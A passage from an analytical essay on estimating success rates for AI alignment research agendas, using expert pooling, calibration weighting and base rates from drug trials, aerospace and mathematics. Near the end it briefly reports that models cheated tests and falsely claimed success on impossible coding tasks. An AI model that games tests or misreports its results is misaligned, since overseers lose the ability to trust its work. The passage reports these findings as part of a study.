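Discussion can bring out information that a formula for combining estimates would miss. If the expert who estimated 5% knows of three unpublished failures, the expert who estimated 50% will probably want to hear about them. But people also defer to confident or senior colleagues, and Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow. They found little or no empirical evidence for choosing one procedure over another. Alignment is a small field in which many researchers know one another's opinions and may review one another's grants, so IDEA's private second estimate seems a sensible compromise.

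### Two ways to average

A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. With equal weights, 5% and 50% pool to 27.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean, and converts the result back into a probability:

√(0.0526 × 1) = 0.229, and 0.229 / 1.229 = 18.7%

The result is lower because odds reflect how extreme an opinion is. Odds of 1 to 19 are far from even odds, so the pessimist's estimate has more influence on the result.

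Geometric pooling also gives the same answer whether the update on new evidence comes before or after pooling. If a new result doubles each expert's odds, the geometric mean of odds gives 31.5% in either order. A linear pool gives 38% if each expert updates first, but 43% if the analyst updates the pooled 27.5%. However, a linear pool preserves disagreement better, which matters when the experts supply whole distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that geometric pooling concentrates probability where the experts agree.

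Colson and Cooke are more worried about a third method, averaging the experts' quantiles, which many analysts use because it is easy. Suppose one expert is sure that between 0 and 10 of 100 agendas will pass, and another is sure that between 45 and 55 will. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 22.5 to 32.5, which both experts have ruled out. A linear pool keeps both original ranges, with half the probability in each. Colson and Cooke cite a test by Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, who checked averaged quantiles against known answers in 33 studies and found the results significantly miscalibrated in 18.

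### Pooling paths instead of gates

The analyst also has to decide when to pool. Suppose one of the two experts gives 5% at all four gates and the other gives 50%. The analyst can pool the two figures at each gate and multiply the results, or multiply each expert's figures to get a path probability and then pool the two path probabilities.

| Rule | Pool each gate, then multiply | Multiply, then pool the paths |
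|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.57% | 3.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.12% | 0.065% |

Under linear pooling, averaging the experts' probabilities for the whole path gives a result more than five times as high as averaging at each gate and then multiplying. The optimist's path probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and the pessimist's is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000, so the average is 3.1%. Averaging at each gate first gives 0.275⁴, or 0.57%. That product is the average of sixteen combinations of the experts' figures. Fourteen of them mix the two experts' figures, such as the optimist's at the first gate and the pessimist's at the other three, so they represent neither expert's view.

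Pooling whole paths keeps each expert's view coherent and implies sensible transition probabilities of 27.5%, 46%, 49.6% and almost exactly 50%. They rise because passing a gate is evidence for the optimist's view. The optimist thought an agenda was ten times as likely to pass the first gate as the pessimist did, so once it passes, anyone who trusted the two equally at the start should trust the optimist ten times as much as the pessimist. The easy and hard agendas showed the same pattern.

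Pooling by gate may make sense when the experts know about different gates. Someone who has spent years deploying models may be worth asking about the fourth gate but not the first. The analyst can then combine the best-informed answers into one path, as long as each estimate for a later gate assumes success at the earlier ones.

Path pooling also has a weakness, which is that the result can depend too little or too much on the pessimist's figure. The linear result stays near half the optimist's figure however small the pessimist's is. If the pessimist's path probability were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 160,000, the linear result would rise only from 3.1% to 3.2%, but the geometric result would rise from 0.065% to 0.8%. The geometric result therefore depends heavily on whether the pessimist really meant 1 in 160,000. An analyst should show each expert the product of their stage probabilities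 before pooling.

A pooled path probability is not enough to determine the size of the portfolio, as with the hopeful and gloomy rows of the first table. At 3.1%, the formula gives 73 agendas for a 90% chance of success, but the average of the chances that 73 agendas would have under each expert's figures is only about 50%, nearly all of it from the optimist. A simulation can preserve this disagreement by using one expert's figures for all four gates in each run.

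### Cooke's scores and weights

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. In the classical model, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for *N* calibration questions. These percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the shares that the expert actually achieves *s*₁ to *s*₄. The calibration score *C* is

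*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

*C* = Pr(χ²₃ > *T*)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. In words, *C* is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. On ten questions, an expert who has two true values outside the 5%-to-95% range, one on each side, and the rest split evenly around the median scores 0.83. With four outside, the score falls to 0.10, and with six, to 0.002.

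An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards information. For each question, let *r*ₖ be the share of the whole scale that bin *k* takes up. The information score *I* is the average, over all the questions, of

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 5, 50 and 95 score zero, because they spread the probability evenly. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.2. The expert's weight is then

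*w* ∝ *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score, treating the pool as one more expert.

Calibration dominates the product because it varies much more than information does. For example, suppose a cautious expert has *C* = 0.83 and *I* = 0.55, and a bold one has *I* = 1.2. The bold expert gets 21% of the weight if four of the ten true values fall outside that expert's ranges, but only 0.5% if six do.

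An expert can also score lower for getting a median exactly right. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who give the same ranges for ten questions. One expert's median exactly matches the true answer on four of them. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the software counts an exact match as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two respectable scores.

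### Whether performance weights earn their cost

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in all but one study, typically by a factor of 3.4.

This comparison overstates the advantage of performance weights because it judges them by the same formula that produced them, and on the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out this problem in an earlier set of studies. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times, but their typical advantage shrank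 to a factor of 1.4.

The remaining advantage of the performance-weighted pools came from their narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted pools, but their calibration scores were about three quarters as high. A funder who mainly fears false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Other researchers have found less favourable results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on the same questions, left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights won in nine, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased. If two experts give heads an 80% and a 20% chance, and a coin lands heads five times in ten, they deserve equal weight. But leaving out one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other, so the pool gives the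 missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, although Cooke is defending his own model. Better independent evidence comes from another team's test, which covered 75 million held-out predictions and did not use Cooke's score. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of them.

The case for some kind of check is stronger than the case for these particular weights. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate (the usual threshold is a calibration score of 0.05). Hemming and colleagues found similarly that only 23 of 58 people who predicted events on the Great Barrier Reef passed. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but their credentials would not have identified them in advance.

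Pooling reduces much of this overconfidence even without weights, because disagreement between overconfident experts widens the combined distribution. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, a third of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% fell below the threshold. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites uncertainty in the weights themselves as another argument for equal weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to, and leave decision-makers to judge whether they are worth the effort.

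Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions, which is considerable effort for a single alignment agenda with only four transition probabilities to estimate. That effort is easier to justify if the same panel judges many agendas.

### Calibration questions for alignment researchers

Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by subject and timing. The best ones are about the same subject as the real questions, and their answers will be known soon after the interview. Questions about past results in the same subject or future results in a neighbouring one rank second. Questions about past results in a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

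Alignment research could supply some of the best questions for testing experts, which are about results that will soon be known. A team about to run an experiment could ask experts by how many percentage points a method will reduce a model's rate of deception. Developers publish safety evaluations with new models, so the analyst could also ask experts to predict figures due the following month.

Results that are known but unpublished would also work, and they include failures. A developer might disclose, after the interviews, how many of the 30 methods it tried on small models last year kept at least half their effect on a large one. Estimating that number closely resembles answering the question about 100 agendas at the second gate. But the developer has to be willing to share the result, and its own staff can't answer the question because they may already know the result. In a small field,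 outsiders may have heard it too.

Analysts have used the classical model almost entirely for continuous quantities. Hanea and Nane report that the version for yes-or-no events has few applications and needs many more questions. Analysts can avoid that version by asking experts how many of 100 agendas would pass, instead of whether one will.

The answers to many alignment questions also depend on a shared cause. If the next generation of models turns out to be unexpectedly good at hiding its reasoning, an expert may be wrong about ten monitoring results at once, but Cooke's formula counts these as ten separate errors. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered related questions, and the standard test wrongly rejected up to 68% of them when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies,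 18 to 21 related questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

A simple correction replaces *N* in the formula with the effective number of questions. Suppose 8 of 20 true values fall outside an expert's ranges, four on each side. The calibration score is 0.006 if the 20 questions are independent but 0.058 if they are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, so the expert's weight before normalisation rises nearly tenfold. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. An analyst would do better to spread the questions across different methods, developers and kinds of misbehaviour.

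A harder problem is that skill at predicting next month's results may not carry over to gates that are years away. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another, and cite two studies in which people who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, which a pipeline also requires. The third and fourth gates depend on models that do not exist yet and on developers' commercial decisions, and a question about a current experiment does not test knowledge of either. Soares and colleagues add that weighting can favour informed but biased experts. The person who best predicts an agenda's next experiment may well be the person running it, who has the most to gain from optimism about the agenda's future.

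Performance weights therefore seem defensible at the first gate, where an analyst can use calibration questions very similar to the forecast question, and perhaps at the second. For the later gates, equal weights require fewer assumptions. The calibration results would still help the analyst spot experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Some of the questions will never resolve, because nobody learns whether an unfunded agenda would have passed. An expert who knows this has little reason to think hard about those questions.

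*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. Somebody who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth has reason to do the same. In a randomised experiment, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for matching real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy.

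Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that the experiment tested something slightly different. Of its 1,284 online participants, those in the reciprocal group predicted the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, rather than one another's. They may have treated that panel as a stand-in for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other's forecasts might behave differently.

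The method also discourages people from using private information. An expert who alone knows of a failed experiment will score better by ignoring it, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. If a panel of ten alignment researchers is split into two teams of five, that chance is 59%. This is a serious drawback, because unpublished failures are what an analyst hopes to learn about from alignment researchers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range scenarios, where the alternative is usually no score at all.

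Peer prediction is a wider family of schemes that compare answers statistically. In the original version, the organiser uses each person's answer to estimate how likely a randomly chosen colleague is to give each possible answer, and rewards the person if that prediction does well. This rewards honesty if everyone else is honest, but participants can also profit by colluding. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people on a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

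Analysts can also use peer prediction to set weights after collecting the forecasts, without paying anyone. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used it to identify the better forecasters in 14 sets of forecasts without looking at their past records, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than those from existing methods. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a related technique for research claims that nobody will retest. It uses everyone's forecasts together to estimate the likely outcomes and how often those estimates are wrong. Such methods can identify the better experts when the panel's errors are random, but they can't detect an error that most of the panel shares.

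A simpler solution may be to make a few questions checkable. Lehmann points out that ordinary scoring against the truth still rewards honesty when there is only a chance that an answer will be checked. A funder could ask experts to predict the results of ten proposed experiments, promise to run one chosen at random, and pay them according to how accurately they predicted its result. This would work at the first gate, where experiments are cheap.

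### Language models as panel members

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and specialists are expensive. Language models can answer the same questions in minutes. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of five experts played by language models, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to estimate quantities in cybersecurity. In one test, the panel received the success rates of various AI agents on a benchmark and predicted the rate for an agent left out of the list. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, predictions correlated with results at 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks, and the average error was about five percentage points.

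These figures are impressive, but the models had a table of comparable cases. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. No such table exists for an alignment pipeline, so its questions are closer to those where the models had less help. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the models' median for 2050 under strong warming was about half that of the human experts. The two models' estimates for 2300 also differed by a factor of 2.6.

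The models' uncertainty was less reliable than their best estimates. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The five personas were also a poor substitute for five experts. In one of the replications, estimates from different personas on the same model began 2.4 percentage points apart, and a round of feedback reduced the gap to 0.5. Estimates from the same persona on different models stayed more than four points apart. An analyst who wants varied opinions therefore needs several models, and even those may have learned from much the same text.

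*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a similar panel to the probabilities in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It gives more weight to experts played by models when their answers change little between rounds. This consistency is easy to measure, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The paper also recommends mixing models with human experts, who can supply recent data and judgement.

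Cooke's weights offer a more direct check, and they are easier to use with models than with people because a model can answer hundreds of calibration questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that the weights helped most when the panel included unreliable models, and that a simple average was competitive when all the models were strong. The calibration questions would have to concern results that appeared after the models' training data ended, or the models might reproduce answers from that data.

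For now, the safest use of a model panel in an alignment study may be to test the questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far below the human ones. The models' written reasoning showed that most of them had averaged over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing, when the question meant only attacks that ended in payment. Rewording the question removed most of the gap. A similar trial might have revealed the confusion over the word "dead" in the melanoma study before any specialist saw the question.

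## Borrowing success rates from other sciences

Drug companies, aerospace engineers and mathematicians have longer track records than alignment researchers, so an analyst can borrow their success rates instead of relying on experts alone. The analyst has to make three choices, each of which can change the estimate as much as the data can: which reference class to use (the set of past cases that supplies the base rate), how to match its stages to the four gates, and how much weight to give the borrowed rates.

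### Choosing a reference class

The reference class problem is that every project belongs to many classes, whose success rates can differ widely. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, estimated that 13.8% of drug programmes that enter human trials end in approval. The figure was 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases and 3.4% for cancer drugs. Someone developing a vaccine against cancer could argue for using either of these last two rates.

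An alignment agenda has no obvious broad reference class. Interpretability looks somewhat like biology, a safeguard against misuse looks like security engineering, and a theoretical agenda looks like mathematics. A narrower class may fit better, but it contains fewer cases. For example, programmes that used a biological marker to select patients had an overall success rate of 10.3%, compared with 5.5% for those that did not. That might be the right comparison for an agenda with an equally good early indicator, but outside cancer the samples were so small that Wong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

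A good reference class contains projects that fail for reasons similar to those in alignment research, in a field that keeps records of failures. The analyst should choose the class before looking at the rates, because otherwise an optimist could pick vaccines, or a pessimist cancer drugs, to get the rate they expect. Energy technologies have long records, but these mostly track costs rather than whether projects succeeded. Drug development is the natural place to start because its records of failures are unusually good.

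### Matching drug phases to the gates

According to BIO (2021), an American biotechnology trade association, a drug that entered human trials had a 7.9% chance of approval in 2011–2020, and the journey took 10.5 years on average. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, list the rates behind that total. The simplest way to borrow them is to match the stages in order:

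| Drug stage | Main question | Pass rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe in a few people? | 52.0% | Works in a small experiment |
| Phase II | Does it help patients? | 28.9% | Works on a frontier-scale model |
| Phase III | Does it help in a large trial? | 57.8% | Survives adversarial testing |
| Regulator's review | Is the evidence good enough? | 90.6% | Used in a released model |

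At these rates, a funder would need 29 agendas for a 90% chance of at least one success, less than half the 63 in the running example.

The second row is the best match. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug that looked good in the laboratory works in patients, much as the second gate tests whether a method that worked on small models works on large ones. The first row is a poor match because drug developers test whether a compound has any effect in cells and animals before Phase I, and a new alignment agenda has not been through any such filter. Wong and colleagues point out that their success rate is higher than the often-quoted 1% to 3% because it counts only drugs that reach human trials.

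The third gate could match either Phase III or the regulator's review. Phase III is a harder test of the same claim, but the company runs it. The review is independent, but the reviewers mostly assess evidence the company supplied. Choosing the review instead of Phase III would raise the third transition probability from 0.58 to 0.91. The fourth gate has no close counterpart, since approval allows a company to sell a drug but doesn't make anyone use it.

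### Discounting a borrowed rate

Suppose the analyst borrows the Phase II rate for the second gate, as 29 successes among 100 drugs. If drugs and alignment agendas were interchangeable, the analyst could add the 29 passes and 71 failures to a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all pass rates as equally likely. The result would be Beta(30, 72), the same distribution as if the analyst had observed 100 agendas reach the gate and 29 of them pass.

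A discount counts each drug as only a fraction of an agenda. At a tenth of their weight, the 100 drugs add 2.9 passes and 7.1 failures:

Beta(1 + 2.9, 1 + 7.1) = Beta(3.9, 8.1)

The mean is 3.9/12, or 0.325, and the pseudo-count is 12. Statisticians call this a power prior because the discount raises the likelihood of the borrowed data, *p*²⁹(1 − *p*)⁷¹, to a power between 0 and 1, here 0.1.

| Weight of each drug | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
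|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(30, 72) | 0.294 | 21% to 39% |
| 1/10 | Beta(3.9, 8.1) | 0.325 | 10% to 60% |
| 1/100 | Beta(1.29, 1.71) | 0.430 | 4% to 91% |

The choice of a tenth is a judgement, because no data set records how much a drug resembles an alignment agenda, so we could not prove that a hundredth is wrong.

The drug data do suggest an upper limit on how much weight borrowed data should get, however. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016) gives Phase II pass rates for 14 disease areas, from 23.7% in psychiatry to 56.6% in blood diseases. Their standard deviation is nearly 10 percentage points, though some of that is noise from small samples. A forecast for a new disease area based on these 14 would be worth only 25 to 30 observations, even though the data cover thousands of drugs. An alignment agenda surely differs from a drug more than one kind of drug differs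 from another, so the borrowed data should count for less than that. A weight of a tenth, which makes the data worth ten observations, and a weight of a hundredth are both within this limit.

The discount can also push the estimate the wrong way. It pulls the mean from 0.29 towards 0.5, so an analyst who discounts heavily because alignment seems harder than pharmacology gets a higher estimate. Lowering the rate before discounting it would be better. For example, halving the odds of 29 to 71 turns 29% into about 17%, and 17 successes in 100 at a tenth of their weight give Beta(2.7, 9.3), with a mean of 0.225.

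The analyst also cannot check the discount by looking at the mean path probability. If the same discount applies to all four drug rates, treated as 100 cases each, the product of the means stays between 6.25% and 7.9% whatever the weight. This range is narrow by coincidence, because four even chances multiply to 6.25%, which is close to the drug figure.

### Two ways to count the same drugs

BIO calculates success rates phase by phase. It divides the number of programmes that advanced from each phase by the number that advanced or stopped, then multiplies the results. Wong and colleagues used 406,038 trial entries from January 2000 to October 2015, covering more than 21,000 compounds, and traced the path of each programme, meaning one drug for one disease. This gave the 13.8% success rate. When they applied the phase-by-phase method to the same data, they got 6.9%.

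The two methods treat missing records differently. Suppose a database shows 100 drugs in Phase II, of which 30 go on to Phase III. Another 20 drugs appear in Phase III with no Phase II record. Counting phase by phase ignores the 20 and gives a pass rate of 30%. Counting path by path assumes that the 20 passed Phase II, so the rate is 50 out of 120, or 42%.

The second answer is better if the trials took place but the records are missing. If a company skipped the phase, the second answer counts the drug as having passed a trial that never happened. Wong and colleagues think this does little harm, because companies skip Phase II when the Phase I results are compelling. The same rule would do more harm in alignment, where it would count RLHF as having passed adversarial testing only because developers use it.

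The borrowed rate depends heavily on the counting method. Wong and colleagues' path-by-path rate for Phase II is 58.3%, about twice BIO's. Borrowing 58 successes in 100 at a tenth of their weight gives a mean of 0.567 for the second gate, compared with 0.325 using BIO's rate.

Wong and colleagues' stage rates also don't multiply to their totals. The path-by-path rates are 66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0% (the last includes the regulator's review). Their product is 22.8%, but the reported total is 13.8%. The phase-by-phase rates multiply to 8.7%, compared with a reported 6.9%. Unfinished programmes seem to explain much of the first gap. Suppose 100 agendas start and 60 pass the first gate. Of those 60, 30 are still working towards the second gate, 15 have passed it and 15 have failed. Multiplying the pass rates at each gate gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Wong and colleagues' formula for the total removes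 the 30 unfinished agendas but keeps the 40 early failures, which gives 15 out of 70, or 21%. That is too low unless the unfinished agendas are likely to do worse than the rest. Since most alignment agendas are unfinished, an analyst should estimate the pass rate at each gate separately.

Anyone estimating success rates also has to decide how long to wait for a next step before counting a project as failed. Wong and colleagues assume that a programme has ended if nothing follows within 360 days of a Phase I trial, 540 days of a Phase II trial or 900 days of a Phase III trial. Similar cut-offs would have counted debate, which was proposed in 2018, as a failure years ago.

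Schuhmacher and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved by the number of drugs tested at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. They did not calculate a rate for each phase, partly because companies increasingly merge or skip phases. The average success rate was 14.3%, and companies ranged from 8% to 23%. This method counts a drug once however many diseases it treats, which helps explain why the result is higher than BIO's. It can also make a very successful company look bad. AbbVie had the lowest rate, although its drug Humira won approval for a dozen conditions and earned nearly $200 billion.

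### A rate that keeps falling

Newer figures from the database that BIO used are lower still. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, put the chance of approval at 6.7% for 2014–2023, based on 10,954 programmes.

| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 58.1% | 85.3% | 9.6% |
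| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Most of the fall is in Phase I, where the pass rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor explains that Phase I used to be mainly a safety check on healthy volunteers, but companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, which makes the phase harder to pass. BIO attributed the earlier part of the decline to more small firms developing drugs and being willing to disclose early failures. Large firms sometimes don't report a failed Phase I programme. If BIO is right, part of the fall is due to more complete reporting of failures rather than worse drugs.

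The decline may have stopped. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the previous year. Over a longer period, the rate has stayed within a fairly narrow range, with *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) finding in published figures going back to 1963 that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials failed. Some of the researchers behind this review belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and it argues for alternatives, but its range is consistent with the industry's own numbers.

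People disagree about what that range means. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes such as poor efficacy or toxicity. Groenen, a critic, suggested that attrition is mainly an economic equilibrium. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply published in September 2026, counters that the evidence doesn't establish this. Chancellor also says a low success rate could reflect a willingness to take riskier bets. If so, a borrowed rate partly measures how much risk drug investors accept. An alignment funder who backs long shots should expect a lower rate than one who backs safe extensions of existing methods, even if the science is equally hard.

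### Where alignment differs from drug development

A drug company can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts its evidence, so everyone can tell when a programme has passed the last stage. An AI developer largely decides for itself whether an alignment method is good enough to use. This probably makes the fourth gate easier to pass and certainly makes a pass less informative.

Drug trials also have fixed endpoints, such as whether patients live longer. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a very capable system will misbehave when it could do serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that they have to rely on proxies instead. Drug failures are also more visible. American law has required companies to register their trials since 2007, whereas an alignment team can drop an idea without telling anyone.

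Finally, AI models change while alignment research is under way, whereas the patients in a Phase III trial have much the same bodies as those in Phase II. A research agenda that began in mid-2016 and took as long as the average successful drug would be finishing about now, but it would have begun before anyone had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The lack of a regulator makes the last gate easier to pass, while the moving target makes the second and third harder. Unrecorded failures mean that a success rate calculated from alignment's own records would look better than a drug rate even if the true odds were the same. Because the net effect of these differences is unclear, widening the distribution is easier to justify than shifting its mean.

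### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often grade a technology on NASA's scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from level 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to level 9 (the technology has been proven in use). *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2022) adapts the scale to machine learning, drawing partly on spacecraft engineering. An analyst could use such a scale to define the alignment gates more precisely, but it is a process for building reliable systems and does not provide pass rates.

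The historical data on readiness levels are mostly durations. NASA's Langley Research Center interviewed staff about how long aeronautical technologies typically take to move from one level to the next. One technology used in Jaguar's 1999 cars took 16 years to move from level 3 to level 9, compared with 11.7 years for GPS. Both reached the top level, but a technology that got stuck at level 5 has no completion time, so we can't use completion times to calculate what share of technologies pass. Completion times also underestimate how long technologies take, because they leave out the slowest projects, which haven't finished.

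El-Khoury and Kenley (2020) set out the assumptions needed to forecast from such data. The weakest is that the levels mark successive points in a technology's development. A stronger one is that the transitions differ measurably from one another, and a still stronger one is that their times or costs are related consistently across technologies. An analyst who applies aerospace durations to alignment needs that last assumption to hold across two fields with little in common. Fahimian and Behdinan point out that the levels only indicate order, so arithmetic on them gives wrong answers. For example, moving from level 6 to 7 may be much harder than moving from 3 to 4.

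Aerospace is more useful as a source of examples of late failure. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three technologies that reached level 6 but were never used on a new aircraft: tiny grooves that reduce drag, coatings that repel insects, and active control of the airflow. The team that studied them concluded that they had failed because of the demands of everyday service. The readiness assessment had left out such requirements, including whether the grooves could withstand wear and whether regulators could certify the airflow system. An alignment method could pass every adversarial test and fail at the fourth gate for similar reasons, perhaps because it makes a model too slow or expensive to run.

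### Waiting times in mathematics

Mathematics seems an attractive reference class for theoretical agendas because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Famous problems have often taken a long time to solve. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture about a century.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. A list of solved problems leaves out those that are still open, which makes the typical wait look too short. It also tends to miss problems solved within a year, because they rarely become famous, and this makes the wait look too long.

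A better method is to fix a list of open problems in advance and count how many are solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, by about 2003, and had solved none of the others by the end of 2025. That is one solution in roughly 153 problem-years (three years for Poincaré and 25 for each of the other six). At the start of 2026, this rate implied about a 4% chance that at least one of the six remaining problems would be solved that year.

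AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six, in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem open since 2002 about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

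This 4% event has a known cause other than luck. The old rate measured how quickly problems were solved when human mathematicians did all the work, which they no longer do. The waiting times are still accurate history, but they are weak evidence of how long the next famous problem will remain unsolved. A larger data set would not have helped, because every case in it would have come from before the change.

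### Will AI labour speed up alignment research too?

Researchers disagree about whether something similar will happen in alignment. Optimists point out that much of the work is easy to check. AI agents can write code, run experiments and look for inputs that break a safeguard, and Anthropic's automated red-teaming system has already matched or beaten the best human submissions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is similarly encouraging about problems that people already understand. A leading proposal would go further and have each generation of AI agents help check the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor may be able to do the research needed to align it.

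AI labour could help even if it didn't change any transition probability, because a single developer with enough AI agents might be able to attempt all 63 agendas in the running example.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to doubt that success rates from other sciences apply to alignment. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, with clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem is crisp. For example, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version that the program Lean can check mechanically. Work on making models more capable is also fairly crisp, because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. In alignment, by contrast, somebody has to judge what a result on a proxy implies about a more capable model, and whether several reassuring results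 all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

People can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The error was tolerable because later experiments exposed it. A mistaken belief that an AI system is safe might come to light only after the system is released, when the damage could be irreversible.

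The paper also predicts that mistakes made by AIs doing research will be harder to catch than those made by humans, because training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. When given impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date and these errors were fairly easy to detect, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it will be.

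The two views are easier to reconcile if each gate is considered separately. The first two gates consist largely of experiments with measurable results, so the hopeful case is strong there. The third and fourth depend more on judgement, and on testers and developers who may not work any faster. There is a small precedent in drug development. Roland reports that at small companies, programmes that used AI passed Phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year window, well above the rate for similar programmes without it, but did no better in Phase II. The sample is small, and too few programmes have finished Phase III to judge the effect there. If the gain held across the industry but were limited to Phase I, it would raise the overall success rate from 6.7% to about 10.6%, and Phase II would still be the main obstacle.

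Speed works in a similar way. The average wait of 53 years in the running example assumes that each stage takes a year. If AI labour cuts each of the four stages to a month, the wait falls to about four and a half years. If it shortens only the first two that much, the wait is still about 12 years, and nearly nine of those years are spent on adversarial testing and deployment.

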